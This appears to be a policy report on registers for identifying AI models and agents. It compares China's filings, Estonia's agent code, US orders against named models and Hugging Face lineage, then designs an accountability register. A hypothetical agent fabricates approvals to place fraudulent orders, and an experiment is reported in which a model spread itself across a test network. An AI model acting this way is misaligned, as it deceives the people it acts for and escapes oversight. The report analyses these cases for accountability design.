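Since March 2022, China has required some providers to file their algorithms with its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The rules first covered recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for a user, in services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A provider must file within ten working days of launching the service, giving its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. It must then display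 its filing number on its website or app, with a link to the public part of the filing.

In August 2023 China extended these duties to generative AI services offered to the public, which must also pass a security assessment if they can influence public opinion. Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, has the filing number Beijing-WenXinYiYan-20230821, which consists of a place, the product's Chinese name and a date. Baidu moved the chatbot to a new model, Ernie 4.0, that October, but the number does not distinguish between the versions before and after the change.

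The regulator had 302 generative AI services on file at the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the total has continued to grow. Another 105 applications registered with local regulators in 2024 because they used a model that someone else had already filed. The regulator says such applications should display that model's name and filing number.

This last rule gives the public information that the EU form leaves out. If the repair chain rented Alder-8B under a similar rule, its customers could see which model its agent was supposed to be using and which company had filed it. They would still have to trust the chain and its hosting company, since they couldn't check the weights using the displayed number or the filing.

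A provider must update its filing within ten working days if the filed information changes. For example, a move from recommending videos to recommending loans would require an update because it would change the declared field of use. A routine fine-tune that left the service's name, purpose and type of algorithm the same would not obviously require one, even if it made the model behave quite differently.

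China also has a national standard, from June 2026, that gives agents digital identities. These can link an act to a registered agent, but establishing which model the agent was using would also require checking its weights when it acted.

### Estonia's agent code

Estonians use a personal digital identity to log in to public services and sign documents. Giving that identity to an AI agent lets it do almost anything they could do online themselves. In June 2026 the government announced that it would give agents their own ID numbers, which would make sharing a personal identity unnecessary (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). Estonia expected to be the first country to do so, but a government spokesperson cautioned that much work remained before it could issue the first code (ABC Color, 2026, *Estonia planea crear identificaciones digitales para agentes de inteligencia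 artificial*).

Estonia's original plan would have let both people and companies register AI agents, with several allowed per person. By October the government had narrowed this to individuals, with one agent each, and intended to see how that worked before going further. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes a code linked to a person and kept in a shared register, where authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting. The minister for economy and industry, Liina Vahtras, argued that agents need state regulation because people give them credit card details to buy things such as flights.

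Experts warned that the plan could create security risks and fail to meet its goals, and both dangers are plausible. If a service accepted the code without also checking a secret key, a fraudster could use someone else's code and get that person blamed. And since the draft allows people to register a code but doesn't require it, someone with bad intentions could let an agent log in as them, and the service would have no sign that an agent was involved.

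Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) describes it as an amendment to the Public Information Act that would link a person to software acting for them. Its stated purpose is to make it possible to tell a person's own acts from those of their agent, and to ensure that the agent's acts are safe, controllable and connected to a specific person. The business newspaper Деловые ведомости reported the approval and this purpose in *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026).

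The code identifies the person an agent acts for, so it doesn't need to identify the model. Like a private key or a company identifier, it could stay the same if the person switched models or ran several copies of the agent.

For the false collision claim, the authorities could quickly find the customer from the code, provided the agent had used it. The customer could then explain what they had told the agent to do. But the code would not help the authorities find out whether the model tended to invent collisions, or warn other people using the same model.

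Limiting each person to one agent keeps the register simple and prevents anyone from spreading complaints across dozens of codes. But it fits poorly with how people use agents, since someone with one agent for email and another for booking travel could get a code for only one of them. The repair chain's own agent could not have a code either, because companies can't register at first. Excluding companies postpones the cases where one operator runs thousands of agents.

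### American orders against named models

The United States has no general public register of AI systems. California's transparency reports are public, but each developer publishes its own. Even without a general register, the federal government has acted against particular models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* describes the case.

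Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights, so it could withdraw a model by no longer offering it. There were no public downloads to trace, so nobody outside Anthropic needed to recognise the models.

An open model would be much harder to withdraw. If the Commerce Department ordered the laboratory to withdraw Alder-8B, the laboratory could delete its download page, but claims-mini would still be on the hobbyist's page and on the repair chain's server. If the order gave only the name "Alder-8B", people could also dispute which models it covered.

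| Model | Why the name isn't enough | What the order could specify |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy called Birch-8B | The weights match but the name doesn't | The hash of the weights |
| Alder-8B after another week of training by the laboratory | The name matches but the weights don't | All versions from the same original training run |
| Alder-Claims and claims-mini | Other people made and named them | All models derived from the weights, and an accepted test of descent |
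| A model distilled from Alder-8B | It contains none of Alder-8B's weights | Models trained on Alder-8B's answers, or models above a stated level of ability |

A hash alone would be a poor choice for such an order, because the laboratory could escape the order with one more training step. The Commission's broad definition of a model would work better here than in an incident investigation. Extending the order to every derived model would close another gap but could go too far. For example, the insurer might have to stop using Alder-Claims because of a dangerous ability that its fine-tuning had removed.

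A customer who used one of Anthropic's models in early June, before its withdrawal, and again in July, after its return, would have had to rely on the company to know whether it was the same version. A dated name would help identify the weights, but it would not show whether the company had changed the instructions or safeguards around the model.

### Model hubs as unofficial registers

Hugging Face is the closest thing to a register for open models, although it was not built as one. It hosts about 2.9 million model repositories, more than 8,000 times the number of generative AI services that China had on file in March 2025.

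An uploader can name a model's parent in a field called "base_model" on its documentation page. Another field records how the two are related, such as whether the new model is a fine-tune, a quantized copy, a merge or an adapter (a small add-on to the original weights). The site uses these fields to draw a family tree. If the insurer and the hobbyist both filled in the fields, anyone looking at Alder-8B could click through to Alder-Claims and then to claims-mini, which would be more useful in a recall than anything in the EU form.

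Uploaders often leave these fields blank. If the share mentioned earlier, more than 60 per cent, held for the whole site, at least 1.7 million repositories would have no documented parent. Nobody knows how many of those are original models and how many have a parent that the uploader left out, which someone planning a recall would want to know.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, the study of Hugging Face that found few models with DOIs, used the declared parents of 1.86 million models to reconstruct family trees. It compared models by their documentation and other metadata, not their weights, and found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. Licences often changed from restrictive to more permissive terms as models passed from one uploader to the next, in many cases contrary to the parent's licence. Documentation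 also became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text.

These changes are a problem for accountability, because investigators have the least other information about the models furthest from the original developer. The study could follow only declared relationships, so it can't show whether models with undeclared parents are better or worse documented. They are probably worse documented, since an uploader who skips one field is likely to skip others.

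Even a completed parent field can be ambiguous, because it names a repository, such as "Alder-8B", rather than a particular commit. If the laboratory replaced the files after the insurer downloaded them, the family tree would link Alder-Claims to weights it didn't come from. Owners can also rename or delete their repositories, which may leave a descendant pointing to a page that no longer exists.

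Unlike the government registers, Hugging Face displays the SHA-256 hash of each large file, which an investigator could compare with the hash of the file on the repair chain's server. A match might lead only to a throwaway account. Models that companies offer only as online services have no downloadable files, so Hugging Face can't help to identify them.

### The registers compared

The table applies the four tests from the start of the report. The EU and Estonian scores are based on the rules as written, since neither register is operating yet.

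| Register | Uniqueness | Persistence through change | Verifiability by an outsider | Connection to a responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Partial: one product, in any number of versions | Partial: the entry can outlast a change of model without recording it | Weak: gives no value to compare with a running system | Strong for public entries, which name the provider |
| China's filings | Partial: one service or model name | Partial: small changes may not require an update | Partial: anyone can look up the number but can't check the model | Strong: names the company that filed |
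| Estonia's agent code | Partial: one person's agent, but not a particular copy or model | Strong for the link to the person, absent for the model | Unclear: depends on how services check the code | Strong, if the agent uses its code |
| United States | No general register; orders can name a model | Weak: a name may not cover later versions or derived models | Weak: outsiders rely on the developer | Strong for closed models, weak for copies of open ones |
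| Hugging Face | Strong: hashes and commits specify exact files | Weak: depends on uploaders declaring the parent | Strong for a file, absent for an online service | Weak: may lead only to an anonymous account |

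## What would a register need in order to support accountability?

A register supports accountability if someone harmed by an AI agent can use their own records to find both a company that must answer for the harm and the model version that was running. No public register allows this yet, but trading and aviation already use most of the necessary parts.

Suppose the repair chain lets its agent, which runs on claims-mini, order spare parts as well as file claims. One Tuesday the agent sends an online parts shop twelve orders of $800 each and charges them to a taxi company's account. The agent marks each order as approved by the taxi company, but the company approved none of them. The shop has already shipped the parts and wants its money.

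### What the register has to contain

The register first has to define what one entry covers. If "claims-mini" meant a weights file in one entry and a finished product in another, two investigators could look up the same name and blame different companies. In aviation, a type certificate covers a design and a registration covers a single aircraft. An AI register could similarly have one entry for each released model version and another for each deployment, such as the chain's ordering system. Sessions are too numerous and brief to have their own entries, so each would carry a credential linked to its deployment's entry.

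Somebody also has to issue the entries and check who is applying, or the hobbyist could register claims-mini in the laboratory's name. Under MiFID II, the European Union's rules for financial markets, a trading firm numbers its own algorithms, but an outside issuer gives the firm its 20-character company code. The repair chain could likewise number its own deployments once a registrar had verified the company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Its registrar would be independent of every company that makes or runs AI, so that governments needn't rely on what companies say about their own agents.

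A register needs a rule for changes to a registered system. Otherwise the chain could replace claims-mini on Wednesday, keep the same entry, and leave investigators testing the wrong model. Under MiFID II, an algorithm's number must be unique to one set of code or one trading strategy, and the firm can't reuse it for another. The firm must also record when it made each material change to its trading software, what the change was, who made it and who approved it. The two-part identifier that medical device regulators use would work well for AI, provided that changes to instructions, tools and weights all counted.

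Entries also need links to their parents, or the insurer could not warn the chain about a fault in Alder-Claims. Signed lineage records could supply these links for models, and AULA has similar links between agents. Under AULA, an agent that copies itself must register the copy before the copy first acts, and the copy's entry names the original. In their report on a workshop about agent infrastructure, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) say that identifiers should work for agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as for those that last 20 years.

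A correct entry is of little use without evidence that it describes the running system. In AULA, the entry contains a cryptographic commitment to the system's state, and separate software checks the running system against that commitment before each action the scheme covers. The agent's credential records whether the model is fixed, changes by version, or is attested by the provider, so the parts shop could ask for stronger evidence before accepting a large order.

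Somebody must have a duty to check entries, because otherwise a company that skipped registration would lose nothing. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that employers face penalties if they fail to check that a new employee may legally work. She proposes a similar duty for businesses that buy AI models or deal with AI agents. Under MiFID II, an investment firm likewise may not make a reportable trade for a client company that should have a company code but has not obtained one.

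The records must outlast the system, because months can pass before an incident is discovered, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. If the chain had deleted claims-mini by then, the hash in the register would identify a file that nobody could test. European exchanges must keep their order records for at least five years. A comparable rule for AI could require the chain to keep its logs and one copy of each model file (only 4 gigabytes for claims-mini).

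Finally, the registrar needs a way to correct and revoke entries, because someone may declare the wrong parent or steal a key. A correction should add to the old entry instead of overwriting it, so that an investigator can still see what the shop saw on Tuesday. Without revocation, the chain's agent would keep passing every check after the fraud was discovered.

### Tracing the fraudulent orders

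With such a register, the shop's own log would be enough to start an investigation.

| Record | What it contains | Whom to ask, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's log | Twelve signed orders, each with a session number and a deployment number | The shop, for the orders and the results of its checks |
| The credential | Permission to place orders of up to $1,000 each until midnight | The registrar, for the name and legal address of the company behind the deployment |
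| The deployment's entry | The ordering system, its model version and its history of changes | The repair chain, for the session's transcript, instructions and tool records |
| The version's entry | The hash of claims-mini and the compression settings | The hobbyist, for any tests and known faults |
| The parents' entries | Alder-Claims, then Alder-8B | The insurer, for details of its fine-tuning, and the laboratory, for its test results |

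The shop can stop following the trail once it has the repair chain's name, because it then has a company to sue. The rest of the trail helps establish why the orders went wrong and who else may have the same problem.

Suppose the transcript shows that the chain told its agent to get approval before ordering, and that the agent invented the approvals. An investigator could give each of the three models the same task 200 times, with the same instructions and tools. If Alder-8B invented an approval once, Alder-Claims 31 times and claims-mini 33 times, the fault probably came from the insurer's fine-tuning. The insurer could then search the register for every version descended from Alder-Claims and warn the companies running them. If the counts were instead 1, 2 and 33, the hobbyist's compression probably caused the fault.

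The register would not have prevented the fraud, because every order had a valid signature and was below the $1,000 limit. AULA goes further by checking each action against rules the responsible company has written in advance, and it can block an action or refer it to a person. But Blycha and colleagues accept that such rules don't constrain anything their author forgot to include. To prevent the fraud, the chain would have needed a rule requiring confirmation from the account holder.

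Once the shop complains, the registrar can suspend the deployment. How quickly this takes effect depends on how other shops check credentials. AULA lets a business use a stored copy of the register, so a shop whose copy predates the suspension may accept the agent until its credential expires. If the agent sends twelve orders an hour, it could place up to 288 more orders there with 24 hours left on its credential, or up to three with 15 minutes left. Short-lived credentials limit the damage, but honest agents must renew them more often and may have to stop work if the issuer is offline.

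### The same orders from an unregistered copy

Suppose a fraudster downloads claims-mini, fine-tunes it for an evening and runs it on a laptop under a new name. The resulting agent fills in the shop's ordinary web form, posing as an employee of the taxi company.

The shop's log contains an IP address, an account number and a delivery address, but no credential, so the police cannot use it to trace the model. They can still follow the parcels, as they would in any other fraud, but they have no deployment to look up and nobody to ask for a transcript.

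If the police found the laptop, the hash of its model would match nothing in the register. Comparing the weights would probably link the model to the Alder-8B family but would not show who had modified it. The laboratory could help test the model, but it would know nothing about the fraudster because it had offered Alder-8B to everyone.

The fraudster might instead steal the repair chain's signing key. The trail would then lead to the chain, whose records should show that its agent never sent the orders. Those records would help clear the chain and prompt the registrar to cancel the key, but the trail would still not lead to the fraudster.

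Bad actors will therefore avoid registration, and some supporters of registration accept this. Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, discuss agents that nobody can trace to a responsible person or company. They suggest refusing services to unregistered agents, but concede that this would mostly catch law-abiding ones. Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, replies that the same is true of banks' identity checks. Some criminals open accounts with false papers, yet nobody proposes abolishing the checks, because what matters is whether they improve behaviour overall.

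This is a good reply where businesses can recognise an unregistered agent. Cowen and Pearson cite the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who would treat such an agent like a ship without a flag, which any law-abiding port may turn away. But the parts shop can't tell whether a person or an agent filled in its form as easily as a port can see that a ship has no flag. It could demand proof from every customer, but that would inconvenience many honest people to stop a few agents.

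Agents that spread by breaking into computers are even harder to control. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a test network in four of five trials, after the researchers had made breaking in trivial. Such copies would have no owner to register them. Refusing to deal with them would make it harder for them to buy computing power or sell their work, but wouldn't remove them from machines they had already taken over.

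### Where somebody could check

Trading firms identify their algorithms because firms can reach an exchange only through a member, and the exchange can refuse a member's orders. MiFID II requires exchanges to be able to identify the algorithm that produced an order by the label a member attached. Aircraft owners register because an unregistered aircraft would have trouble using airports. Under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, an aircraft can't be validly registered in two countries at once, so its owner can't choose between two conflicting records.

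AI has several partial equivalents.

| Checkpoint | What it could require | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment companies | A valid credential before an agent pays | Cryptocurrency, or an agent that uses a person's card as if it were that person |
| Cloud computing companies | A verified customer and a registered deployment | A model on the user's own computer |
| App stores | A deployment number for each app that contains an agent | Websites and software that people install directly |
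| Model hubs | A hash and a declared parent for each upload | False declarations, and files that people share elsewhere |

Cowen and Pearson would start with computing power, since no agent can run without it. This makes sense for large models and for operators running thousands of agents, but it would not affect claims-mini, which fits on a laptop. The payment company is better placed to check the fraudulent orders, because it could have asked the taxi company whether it had authorised an agent to use its account.

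Governments can misuse checkpoints. Broughel's example is Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department began pressing banks in 2013 to drop lawful customers such as payday lenders and gun dealers. The department ended it in 2017 after acknowledging that it was hurting legitimate businesses. Broughel thinks checkpoints are defensible if a public law defines the conduct they target. Such a law should also let a company appeal if a payment firm or cloud provider wrongly refuses its agent, since either refusal could stop the company from trading.

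### Who should have to register

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, would encourage registration through incentives, and proposes three levels:

1. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
2. Standard registration adds a description of the agent and gives its operator legal protections in return. According to Blycha and colleagues, the description includes the agent's function, the responsible deployer, its access to data and its degree of autonomy.
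3. Full registration also requires a bond, which is money set aside to pay for harm, and a contract that settles how to resolve disputes.

Werbach expects insurers to use this information to price their policies, which would give operators another reason to register. The system could then keep growing without a government mandate. If the repair chain had posted a $10,000 bond, the parts shop could have recovered its $9,600 without a long lawsuit. But a description of the agent's function and deployer would not identify its model, so tracing the fault to Alder-Claims would still require a version entry and links to its parents.

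Arbel and colleagues, who propose companies run by AIs, give four reasons why voluntary registration would leave gaps. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to choose a registered one. An agent can lie about its registration. Both sides of an illegal deal may prefer secrecy. And a business may not check whether an agent is registered, because checking costs money and could drive customers away.

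Because of these gaps, they want the law to make registration and checking compulsory. Their register would also publish each agent's permissions, such as a spending limit, so a shop could check an order against them in a fraction of a second. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm. This would give the parts shop a strong reason to check, although a small shop could face a large bill for one mistake.

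AULA has the widest scope of these proposals. Blycha and colleagues want an entry for every agent that takes consequential actions and every dataset those agents use in the activities the scheme covers. This would help trace faults in data as well as models, but it would be a lot of work. They have yet to test how much harm the scheme would prevent or what it would cost. Two companies, Nooriam and LexChip, have applied for patents on the architecture. Nooriam also maintains the open protocols that would connect different registers, so a government adopting AULA should first settle the terms on which others could build and run it.

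Open-source developers could bear much of the burden of a broad mandate. If the hobbyist had to test and register every compressed model before uploading it, they might give up or upload it anonymously. Most of the duty should instead fall on whoever deploys a model for an important purpose. The hobbyist would then supply only a hash, the parent's name and the compression settings, most of which software could fill in automatically. The repair chain, which profits from the agent, would pay for testing and keep the logs. Hobbyists might still lose some users, because companies would probably prefer models with fuller records.

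Hadfield also proposes a separate register for the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government how they trained and tested a model and what risks they knew of, and the government would keep this confidential. The proposal originally covered only models larger than GPT-4, so it would not have applied to the developers of Alder-8B. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open model for its own internal use should have to check the model's registration.

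Limiting the rules to high-impact actions would reduce the burden further, because most uses of AI would then need no registration. Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version that covers areas such as finance, health care, critical infrastructure and driving. Hadfield and colleagues observe that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They would set stricter requirements for agents that open accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials.

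It is hard to decide which actions should require registration. If registration were compulsory only for orders above $1,000, an agent could avoid it by placing twelve orders of $800. The rule could instead apply to the total that one operator's agents spend in a day, but a shop can't add up an operator's orders unless it knows which agents belong to that operator. A spending threshold would also not have covered the false murder tip, which involved no money. A police website that required every visitor to prove they were human might discourage witnesses who want to stay anonymous. It would be more practical to require companies to register agents that submit forms to public authorities, and to penalise companies that don't.

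### Surveillance and attacks on the register

A register could create a detailed record of people's lives. If the parts shop, an airline and a clinic all asked the registrar about the same agent, the registrar could work out what its owner was buying and where they were going.

The proposals try to prevent this by separating an agent's identifier from its owner's name. In AULA, anyone can look up an agent's public entry, which doesn't name the owner. The registrar holds the name and discloses it only as the law provides. Arbel and colleagues compare their version to a credit card, since a shop can check that a card is valid without access to the bank's file on the customer.

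The workshop's proposal gives agents pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, normally a different one for each business the agent deals with. A neutral organisation would hold the sensitive details and release them through legal process if the agent caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues would let each business decide how much to check, and they think companies could begin with existing standards and no new law. But the parts shop might then choose not to check at all, which is one of the gaps Arbel and colleagues want a mandate to close.

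Businesses can also protect privacy by checking signatures against a stored copy of the register instead of asking the registrar about every transaction. Revocations then take effect later, as in the case of the 288 orders. A sensible compromise would be to use the stored copy for small orders and ask the registrar about large ones.

None of this protects people from a government that can order the registrar to hand over names without approval from an independent court. The strongest safeguard against such a government is not to collect the information. A law could require registration for agents that businesses and public bodies operate, and for a short list of high-impact actions, while exempting an individual's agent that books restaurants or answers email.

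A central register would also be a target for criminals and foreign governments, who might steal the names, add false entries or take the register offline. Several approved registrars could each hold the names of their own customers, so that one theft would not expose everyone. The public part could be an append-only log, with copies held by outside organisations, which would make it hard to change an old entry unnoticed. A thief with a registrar's signing key could still create new entries that looked valid, so the registrars would need a tested way to replace a key and withdraw everything the thief had signed.

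An attack that took the register offline could stop honest agents from trading. The parts shop would need a rule for this in advance, such as accepting small orders based on its last stored copy of the register and holding larger ones until it was back online.
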